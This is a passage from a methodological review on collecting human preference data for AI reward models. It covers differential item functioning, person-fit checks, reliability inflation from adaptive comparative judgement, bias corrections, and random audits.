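People seemed to differ in how much they rewarded length, but a median of six conversations each was too few to measure individual preferences. In simulations with differences as large as those estimated, the weights on length from two halves of a person's conversations correlated at only 0.044. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, a correlation of 0.5 would take about 65 conversations in each half. Adaptive selection might need far fewer, because it can choose pairs of responses that differ greatly in length. In PRISM, the models were instructed to stay under 50 words, which limited those differences.

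The data come from crowdworkers and models of late 2023, and the survey measured priorities only once. The associations may not be causal, since longer responses can also contain better information.

### Same taste, different reading

An item shows differential item functioning if, at the same trait level θ,

P(positive answer | θ, group 1) ≠ P(positive answer | θ, group 2)

A difference in the groups' overall results is not enough, because one group may simply have more of the trait.

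Suppose English and Polish speakers compare polite responses with plainer ones. The trait θ is how much a person values politeness, and a positive answer means choosing the polite response. In one pair, the polite response begins "You might perhaps like to restart the router." English speakers take this as courtesy, and 50 per cent of them choose it, compared with only 33 per cent of Polish speakers.

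One explanation is that the groups value politeness equally, but Polish speakers read "might perhaps" as doubt about whether restarting will work. The pair then has a difficulty of 0 for English speakers and 1 for Polish speakers. In both groups, 25 per cent of people have a trait level of −2, 50 per cent have 0 and 25 per cent have 2.

The other explanation is that both groups read the response the same way, but fewer Polish speakers value politeness. In that case, 55, 35 and 10 per cent of Polish speakers are at the three levels. The table shows how often people would choose the polite response.

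| Value placed on politeness | English speakers | Polish speakers, if they read it differently | Polish speakers, if their taste differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (−2) | 12% | 5% | 12% |
| Middle (0) | 50% | 27% | 50% |
| High (2) | 88% | 73% | 88% |
| Whole group | 50% | 33% | 33% |

The overall figures are the same under both explanations, so the developer needs to compare people at the same trait level to find out which is right. If the groups read the response differently, the gap remains at every level, and the developer should rewrite the response. If they differ only in taste, the gap disappears, and the developer could offer plainer responses to the people who prefer them.

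The analyst has to estimate each person's trait from their answers to other pairs, and needs many people to make the comparison. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap at the middle level alone would require about 66 people from each group at that level.

### Why the test needs fair items

The other pairs can reveal how much a person values politeness only if both groups read them the same way. Psychometricians call items that they trust to be read the same way anchor items. Without anchors, the model can't separate a difference in how much the groups value politeness from a difference in how they read the pairs. Its predictions depend only on the gap between a person's trait and a pair's difficulty, so lowering every Polish speaker's trait by one point and making every pair one point easier for them would change no prediction. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023)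 gives the general version of this result.

Suppose there are ten pairs, and only the router pair is harder for Polish speakers. If we use the other nine as anchors, we conclude that the router pair is unfair and that the groups value politeness equally. If we use the router pair as the anchor, we assume it is fair and conclude that Polish speakers value politeness one point less and that the other nine pairs are all too easy for them. Both conclusions fit the answers equally well.

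Most people would find the account with one odd pair more plausible, and many statistical methods choose it by assuming that most items are fair. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) warns that results can mislead if even one anchor is unfair. Assuming that most items are fair is risky for translated responses, because the same problem can affect every polite phrase. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of these methods, lists widespread unfairness without known anchors as an open problem.

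A flagged item can still be a good one. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), most of the words linked to flagged test questions seemed to reflect smaller skills that the test was meant to cover. Similarly, the router pair might measure a taste for confident answers as well as polite ones. If Polish speakers care more about confidence, adding that trait to the model would explain the gap, which the developer should then treat as a difference in taste.

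To investigate, researchers can ask both groups which response is more polite and which sounds more certain, separately from which they prefer. If the groups agree on both descriptions but prefer different responses, a difference in taste is the more likely explanation.

### Tests on human and AI raters

Applications of these tests to human ratings of AI output are hard to find, and the closest work concerns hate speech. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) tested whether annotators of different ages and personalities used a set of questions about hateful content in the same way, and found that they did not. According to the study, this result doesn't directly show how their beliefs about hate speech differ.

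Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, looked for similar differences in AI raters. They used a scale that earlier researchers had built from the answers of 11,143 people, which gives each social media comment a score and each of ten questions a difficulty. They held these values fixed, had nine AI models answer the same questions, and estimated how much each model's strictness changed with the group a comment targeted.

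Of the 126 adjustments, 82 were statistically significant. All nine models detected hatefulness more readily than expected in comments targeting Muslims. The human scale was the anchor, so this result is relative to human judgement. It would look the same if the models were unbiased and people had been too lenient towards those comments.

Developers could apply the same method to human preferences by comparing how annotators from different language groups judge the same AI responses. They would need to record each annotator's group and have many people judge the same pairs, which is rare in preference datasets.

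### Checks on a single respondent

Person-fit statistics measure how well one person's answers match a model's predictions. A common one is infit:

infit = Σ(y − p)² / Σp(1 − p)

Here y is 1 if the person chose the first response and 0 otherwise, p is the predicted probability of that choice, and the sums run over all the person's answers. Infit is about 1 when the answers vary as much as the model predicts. Higher values mean the answers are less predictable than that, and lower values mean they are more predictable.

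Suppose someone judges 20 pairs of responses, and the model gives the higher-scoring response an 80 per cent chance of being picked each time. Infit is 1.0 if the person picks that response 16 times, 2.1 if they pick it 10 times and 0.25 if they pick it every time.

In *Howzat?*, Brown, Weill-Tessier and colleagues (2024) used infit in a study of programming hints written by AI models and by teachers. Java educators saw two hints at a time and picked the better one, and at least eight educators judged the hints for each piece of student code. Some educators had high infit, but the researchers kept them because disagreeing with other judges doesn't make someone a bad judge. The researchers also checked whether these educators had rushed, and found no link between infit and speed.

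A high infit doesn't show whether someone has unusual taste or is careless. Clara, who agreed with the majority about facts but not about style, would have an infit of about 1.5 on pairs with one-point gaps, the same value expected from someone tossing a coin.

Repeated items would distinguish the two, because Clara would give the same answers again. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) similarly argues that raters don't need to agree as long as each interprets the questions consistently. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people judge how similar pairs of AI responses were. As checks, it repeated some pairs in reversed order after a long delay and included pairs of identical responses to catch inattention. People gave the identical pairs the maximum similarity score in 46 of 48 judgements.

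Even together, person fit and repeated items leave several explanations open:

| Respondent | Fits the model's predictions | Gives the same answer again |
|---|---|---|
| Has unusual tastes | No | Yes |
| Reads the question differently | No | Yes |
| Has no view and picks the longer response | Depends on the pairs | Yes |
| Has no view and picks at random | No | Half the time |
| Has changed their mind | Depends on the session | No |

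Three repeated pairs would also take up a fifth of a 15-question test and provide little information about one user. Someone choosing at random would match all three of their earlier answers 12.5 per cent of the time, while someone who picks their favourite 90 per cent of the time would match all three only 55 per cent of the time. Repeats are therefore more useful for checking a whole dataset.

Repeated choices don't show why someone changed an answer either. Some participants in the kidney study relied on fewer considerations in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been tired or may have worked out what mattered to them. A developer would want to ignore the change if the participants were tired, but learn from it if they had settled on a view. The researchers conclude that developers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

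In the study by Chen, Zheng and Zhu, the reasons people gave for choosing a response closely followed how they had perceived it, but had little relation to measured features such as length. Asking for reasons may therefore help a developer discover that Polish speakers took "might perhaps" as doubt, but is less likely to help them discover that someone chose a response because it was longer.

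## Errors that adaptive selection introduces

Adaptive selection can distort results even when people have stable preferences and answer every question carefully. The best evidence comes from adaptive comparative judgement in education, where teachers and examiners rank pupils' work by comparing two pieces at a time, and software uses the results so far to choose the next pair. The way the software chose pairs inflated the very high reliability that early projects reported.

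### Ranking portfolios two at a time

A project at Goldsmiths, University of London, developed adaptive comparative judgement with Alastair Pollitt between 2004 and 2010. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a trial in which 28 judges compared 357 design portfolios. The software paired portfolios at random in the first round and by number of wins in the next three. It then estimated scores after every round and paired portfolios about 0.67 points apart, so that the stronger one had a two-in-three chance of winning. The judges made less than 6 per cent of the possible comparisons, yet the reported reliability was 0.95. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reports a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays.

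These figures are values of a statistic called scale separation reliability:

reliability = (S² − E²) / S²

Here S is the standard deviation of the estimated scores and E is their typical standard error. The result should be the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in quality. If E is 0.7 and S is 1.5, the result is 0.78. If something stretches the scores to three times their proper spread and E stays the same, the result rises to 0.98, although the judges are no more consistent.

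### How close pairing stretches the scale

Suppose 100 essays are equally good and the judges decide every comparison by tossing a coin. The first round produces 50 winners and 50 losers. If the software pairs essays at random for nine more rounds, about 25 comparisons in each round match a first-round winner with a first-round loser, and each group wins half of them. After all ten rounds, the first-round winners have won 59 per cent of about 275 such comparisons, which gives them a lead of 0.37 points. The lead keeps shrinking as more results come in.

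If the software then pairs first-round winners only with each other, and losers only with each other, the winners' record against the losers stays at 50 to 0. Without a prior or a penalty, the best-fitting estimate of the winners' lead is infinite.

Real software is less rigid, because a first-round winner that loses its next comparison can meet a first-round loser that wins. But evidence against an early fluke still accumulates more slowly than under random pairing. Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer explain in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm* that the method "capitalizes on chance", a phrase they take from earlier critics, because it chooses pairs using scores based on only a few judgements. At the same time, the standard error may fall because close pairs are informative. A larger S and a smaller E both raise the reported reliability.

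Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment used simulations to demonstrate the problem in 2015. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015), a conference paper on that work, reported that even random judgements could produce a reliability above 0.8. The correct figure would be zero, since random judgements contain no information about quality.

Pollitt objected that the simulations didn't represent real assessments. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, therefore tested the method on 150 English essays from GCSE exams, which pupils in England take at 16. Eighteen examiners judged adaptively chosen pairs, with about 14 judgements per essay, and 16 others judged random pairs, with about 13 per essay. They also had examiners compare nearly every possible pair among 20 of the essays, to measure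 how far the adaptive scale had stretched.

In the final results, published in 2019, the adaptive study reported a reliability of 0.97, which fell to 0.84 after correcting for the stretching. This was still higher than the random study's 0.72, although the two studies used different judges. However, the higher reliability brought no visible gain in validity. Scores from random pairs correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essay and for another essay by the same pupil.

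The same problem also appeared when Digital Assess, the company that ran the Goldsmiths software, had two groups of judges rank the same essays for the International Baccalaureate. The reported reliability was 0.95, so the two sets of scores should have correlated at about that level if both groups were judging the same quality. According to Kimbell, the correlation was 0.64. Two similar studies in mathematics reported reliability of around 0.9 and found correlations of 0.86 and 0.87, so the inflation isn't always large.

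### Correcting the estimates

Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, tested ways to remove the bias. They simulated 100 essays, each compared 20 times, and paired them either at random or adaptively, by number of wins. All four penalties they tried worked well with random pairs. With adaptive pairs, all four made strong essays look too strong and weak ones too weak, though the distortion was much smaller with one penalty than with the others.

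The most common penalty, the ε-adjustment, changes w wins out of m comparisons to w + 0.3(1 − 2w/m). It reduces an essay's 20 wins out of 20 to 19.7 but leaves 10 out of 20 unchanged. Under adaptive pairing, a strong essay is mostly compared with other strong essays and wins about half the time, so the penalty hardly affects it.

The better penalty, the α-adjustment, adds a fraction of a win and a loss between every two essays, including pairs that were never compared. With 100 essays and α = 0.3, each essay gets an extra 0.003 of a win and 0.003 of a loss against every other essay. These additions pull distant groups back together.

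Hamilton and Tawn also reanalysed the GCSE data. The table shows the standard deviation of the estimated scores.

| Penalty | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | not available | 1.52 |
| ε-adjustment | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| α-adjustment, α = 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| α-adjustment, α = 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The combined data include about 31 judgements per essay, so they give the best estimate of the true spread. Without a penalty, the adaptive scores were about three times too spread out. Setting α to 0.5 corrected this but compressed the scores from random pairs too much, so no single setting suits both adaptive and random pairs.

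Hamilton and Tawn prefer to estimate the bias with a bootstrap. They treat the estimated scores as true, simulate the whole assessment 40 times with the same pairing rule, and measure how much the new estimates differ from the original scores on average. If an essay starts at 3.0 and the simulations give it 3.8 on average, the estimated bias is 0.8 and the corrected score is 2.2. In their tests this reduced the bias almost to zero, but they couldn't apply it to the GCSE data because they didn't have the details of the pairing algorithm. Anyone who collects preferences adaptively should therefore keep the exact selection code along with the answers.

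The two commercial platforms reacted differently. No More Marking, the larger, stopped investigating an adaptive scheme of its own. Digital Assess kept adaptive pairing but weakened it. Its researchers recommended a minimum gap of 1.5 to 2.5 points between paired essays. They also recommended not trusting the reliability figure until each essay had been through 15 rounds with a 1.5-point minimum, or 12 with a 2.5-point minimum. RM Education later bought the algorithm and adopted the recommendations in its product RM Compare. Bramley told Kimbell that the 1.5-point minimum was sensible.

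RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar* accepts that the inflation was real. For important decisions, it recommends starting with about 10 comparisons per essay and continuing until the reported reliability reaches 0.8. Both numbers come from *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025), a review of 101 datasets that found this statistic to be a reliable proxy for agreement between judges. But 10 comparisons is below the minimum of 12 to 15 rounds that the algorithm's developers recommended. Stopping at a target reliability is also risky when the pairing rule can inflate it. In the 2015 simulations, run before the algorithm was changed, random judgements produced a reliability above 0.8.

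### What adaptive pairing gains

Hamilton and Tawn see the move away from adaptive pairing as a loss, because close pairs give more information per judgement. The size of the gain depends on the true spread of the scores. With a standard deviation of 1.9, which Bramley considers realistic, a random pair provides 0.125 units of Fisher information on average, half the maximum of 0.25. A pair 1.5 points apart provides 0.149, only 20 per cent more than a random pair, and a pair 2.5 points apart provides 0.070, less than a random pair. The safer rule therefore gives up most of the extra information that close pairs provide.

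Digital Assess's researchers used a standard deviation of 6.6 for expert judges. With that spread, a random pair provides only 0.042 units of information, and a pair 1.5 points apart provides three and a half times as much. Adaptive pairing is clearly worthwhile in that case. But if estimates of the spread come from earlier adaptive sessions, the stretching may have inflated them too.

Verhavert and colleagues propose a way to keep the gain. They first calibrate a reference set of essays using mostly random pairs, then hold its scores fixed and compare each new essay only with essays from this set. An ordinary adaptive test likewise keeps item difficulties fixed while a pupil answers. In their simulation, 20 comparisons per new essay gave an average reliability of 0.93, against 0.77 for the mostly random method, and the scores weren't too spread out. These figures leave out the comparisons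 needed to calibrate the reference set, and the new essays were unusually varied, which favours adaptive pairing.

The reference set also has to be accurate. In a test with real examiners, 20 essays had a standard deviation of 2.15 in the original ranking. When the researchers placed them on a reference set with a reliability of 0.91, the standard deviation was between 2.23 and 2.27. With a reliability of 0.50, it was between 3.03 and 3.40.

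For AI preferences, a system such as PReF resembles the reference set because it freezes its features before it questions a new user. Repeatedly retraining a shared reward model and using it to choose the next pairs is closer to Pollitt's original method. It is unclear whether reward model scores stretch to the same degree, since the models score responses through shared features instead of estimating each score separately. If they did, this would have little effect on picking the best of several responses, because stretching alone doesn't change their order. It would affect reinforcement learning more, since tripling the rewards has the same effect as cutting the penalty for moving away from the original model to a third.

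### When the selection rule can be ignored

Statisticians call a selection rule ignorable if they can estimate the parameters without including the rule in the calculation. Hamilton and Tawn show when this holds for comparisons. The probability of everything that happened in a session is

P(answers and pairs) = ∏ P(answer | pair, scores) × ∏ P(pair | earlier answers)

The symbol ∏ means that we multiply the terms for all the comparisons. If the software chooses each pair using only the recorded answers and perhaps some random numbers, the second product doesn't contain the unknown scores, so including it doesn't change which scores best fit the data.

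Maximum-likelihood estimation can leave out the selection rule when computing an estimate from a given set of data, but the rule still affects which sets of data are likely to arise, so the estimates can be biased. Suppose we toss a fair coin until the first head and estimate the chance of heads as the share of tosses that land heads. One head in two tosses gives an estimate of 0.5 whether we planned to stop at the first head or after two tosses. But averaged over many repetitions, stopping at the first head gives 0.69, while a fixed number of tosses gives 0.5. Bayesian analysis can also leave out the selection rule, and its probabilities will be right on average if both the prior and the model are right.

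The selection rule is no longer ignorable when it uses information that the analysis leaves out. Suppose half of all users give brevity a weight of 2 and the other half don't care about it. If everyone compares two responses that differ by one point on brevity, the shorter one is chosen 69 per cent of the time. If an app instead asks the question only after a user complains about a long answer, and 80 per cent of the users who complain care about brevity, the shorter one is chosen 80 per cent of the time. If the dataset doesn't include the complaints, an analyst can't tell from the answers that the sample is unusual.

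### The question the model never asks

The protection also requires a correct model. If the model is wrong, an adaptive rule can skip the questions that would expose the error.

Suppose earlier users cared about brevity but not about warmth. For a new user, the system therefore starts both weights at zero, with a variance of 1 for brevity and 0.01 for warmth. It can ask about pairs that differ by 2 points on one of the two features. If we assume the user is always equally likely to choose either option, the D-optimal gain is log(1 + 0.25 × 4 × 1), or 0.69, for the first brevity question and log(1 + 0.25 × 4 × 0.01), or 0.01, for a warmth question.

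Each answer about brevity makes the next one less valuable, but it takes about 100 of them before the rule rates a warmth question as equally useful, so a 15-question test would never ask about warmth. If this user's warmth weight is actually 2, they would pick the warmer response 98 per cent of the time, while the system predicts 50 per cent. The system would also report a standard deviation of only 0.1 for that weight, although the true value is 20 standard deviations from its estimate.

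Random questions would soon produce answers that contradict the same mistaken prior. The adaptive test collects no such answers because the two responses in each pair it chooses are equally warm, and checking its predictions on more pairs chosen by the same rule wouldn't help for the same reason. The error is worse if the model has no feature for warmth, since the calculated gain from asking about it is then exactly zero. The test can also ask too much about a feature, as when a pooled model keeps asking about length because its users are evenly split on it.

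### Coverage of prompts and people

Test-makers use exposure control to stop an adaptive test from relying on the same few items, partly so that the items don't leak. Chang and Choe (2025), in *Bayesian information theoretic model-averaging stochastic item selection for computer adaptive testing*, give another reason, using the example of a questionnaire that the US government developed to help assess disability claims. If the test keeps choosing the same items, it can concentrate on a few impairments and miss others. Chang and Choe point out that no model fits real answers perfectly, so it matters which items a person answers.

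Chang and Choe's remedy is to choose items at random but favour the useful ones. For each remaining item, the method estimates Δ, the expected distance between the trait estimate after that item and the estimate from the full item bank. It then draws the next item with probability proportional to e^(−Δ). If three items have Δ values of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0, their chances are 47, 34 and 19 per cent, whereas the usual rule would always pick the first. In their simulations, the method improved both item exposure and the balance between accuracy and test length.

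Leaked questions are a smaller concern with preference data, and the equivalent of exposure control is making sure the data covers a range of prompts and people. A selection rule might choose mostly poems, because the reward model's predictions about them are uncertain, and almost no medical questions, where its predictions are confident but wrong. A rule that also chooses annotators can gradually stop selecting those who disagree with the current ranking. Developers can set a minimum share for each kind of prompt and each group of people, and let the rule choose within those limits.

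If the software records the probability of every choice, developers can also correct for uneven coverage afterwards. Suppose poems make up 10 per cent of the prompts but 40 per cent of the comparisons. Giving each poem comparison a weight of 0.25 and every other comparison a weight of 1.5 restores the original proportions. This works only if every kind of prompt had some chance of selection, since developers cannot reweight comparisons about medicine if none were collected.

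### Random audits and independent judges

The simplest safeguard is to choose a share of the comparisons at random and keep them out of training. With a budget of 2,000 comparisons, holding out 10 per cent leaves 200 for testing. If the reward model predicts 70 per cent of these correctly, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 6 points. This accuracy estimate is rough, but the selection rule does not bias it.

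An audit can also uncover a missing feature. Suppose 5 per cent of the pool consists of pairs that differ mainly in warmth, and the model predicts even odds for all of them. The audit will contain about ten such pairs. If annotators choose the warmer response in all ten, the model's predictions are almost certainly wrong, because even odds would produce that result only once in 1,024 audits. Someone still has to look at the failed predictions and notice what they have in common. For tests of individual users, asking 1,000 users one random question each would provide a large audit with little effort from each user.

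Held-out judgements also reveal stretched scores. If the scores are three times too far apart, as in the GCSE study, a true gap of 1 point appears as 3. The model then predicts that the better response will win 95 per cent of the time, but it wins only 73 per cent. The error is much harder to see in close pairs, where a true gap of 0.1 appears as 0.3 and the model predicts 57 per cent instead of 52. The held-out pairs therefore also need to be chosen at random.

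Jayasinghe and colleagues propose a new reliability measure that compares the spread of the estimated scores with their Bayesian uncertainty. The measure rose with accuracy in their simulations. But like the older statistic, it comes from the same model and answers as the scores, so it can't replace a check against new judgements.

Random pairs also make it easier to check judges against each other, because all the judges receive pairs of similar difficulty. Verhavert and colleagues couldn't use misfit statistics to tell whether their examiners had grown tired, because adaptive selection had given some of them harder pairs than others.

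Another safeguard is to have two independent groups judge the same material, as in the International Baccalaureate study. The correlation of 0.64 between the two groups' scores estimates the reliability of one group's scores. By the standard formula for combining two equal tests, averaging both groups' scores would raise the reliability to about 0.78, so the second group also makes the final scores more reliable.

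When we check reliability by comparing two groups of judges, each group needs its own adaptive session. If we instead split the judges from a single session, both halves have judged pairs that the software chose using everyone's answers. An essay that won by luck in one half will also have been paired with high-scoring essays in the other, and can get a high score in both. RM Compare's *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement* cites a 2025 study of spoken English in which reliability of at least 0.90 was accompanied by strong agreement between halves. This evidence is more convincing if each half had its own session.

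A developer could check the reliability of adaptive scores by giving two groups of annotators separate adaptive sessions, training a reward model on each group's answers and comparing the two models on random pairs. Disagreement between the models would show that the scores depend on chance in the early answers or on who did the judging. But if both models started with the same features and none of those features represented warmth, the models could agree closely and both be wrong.
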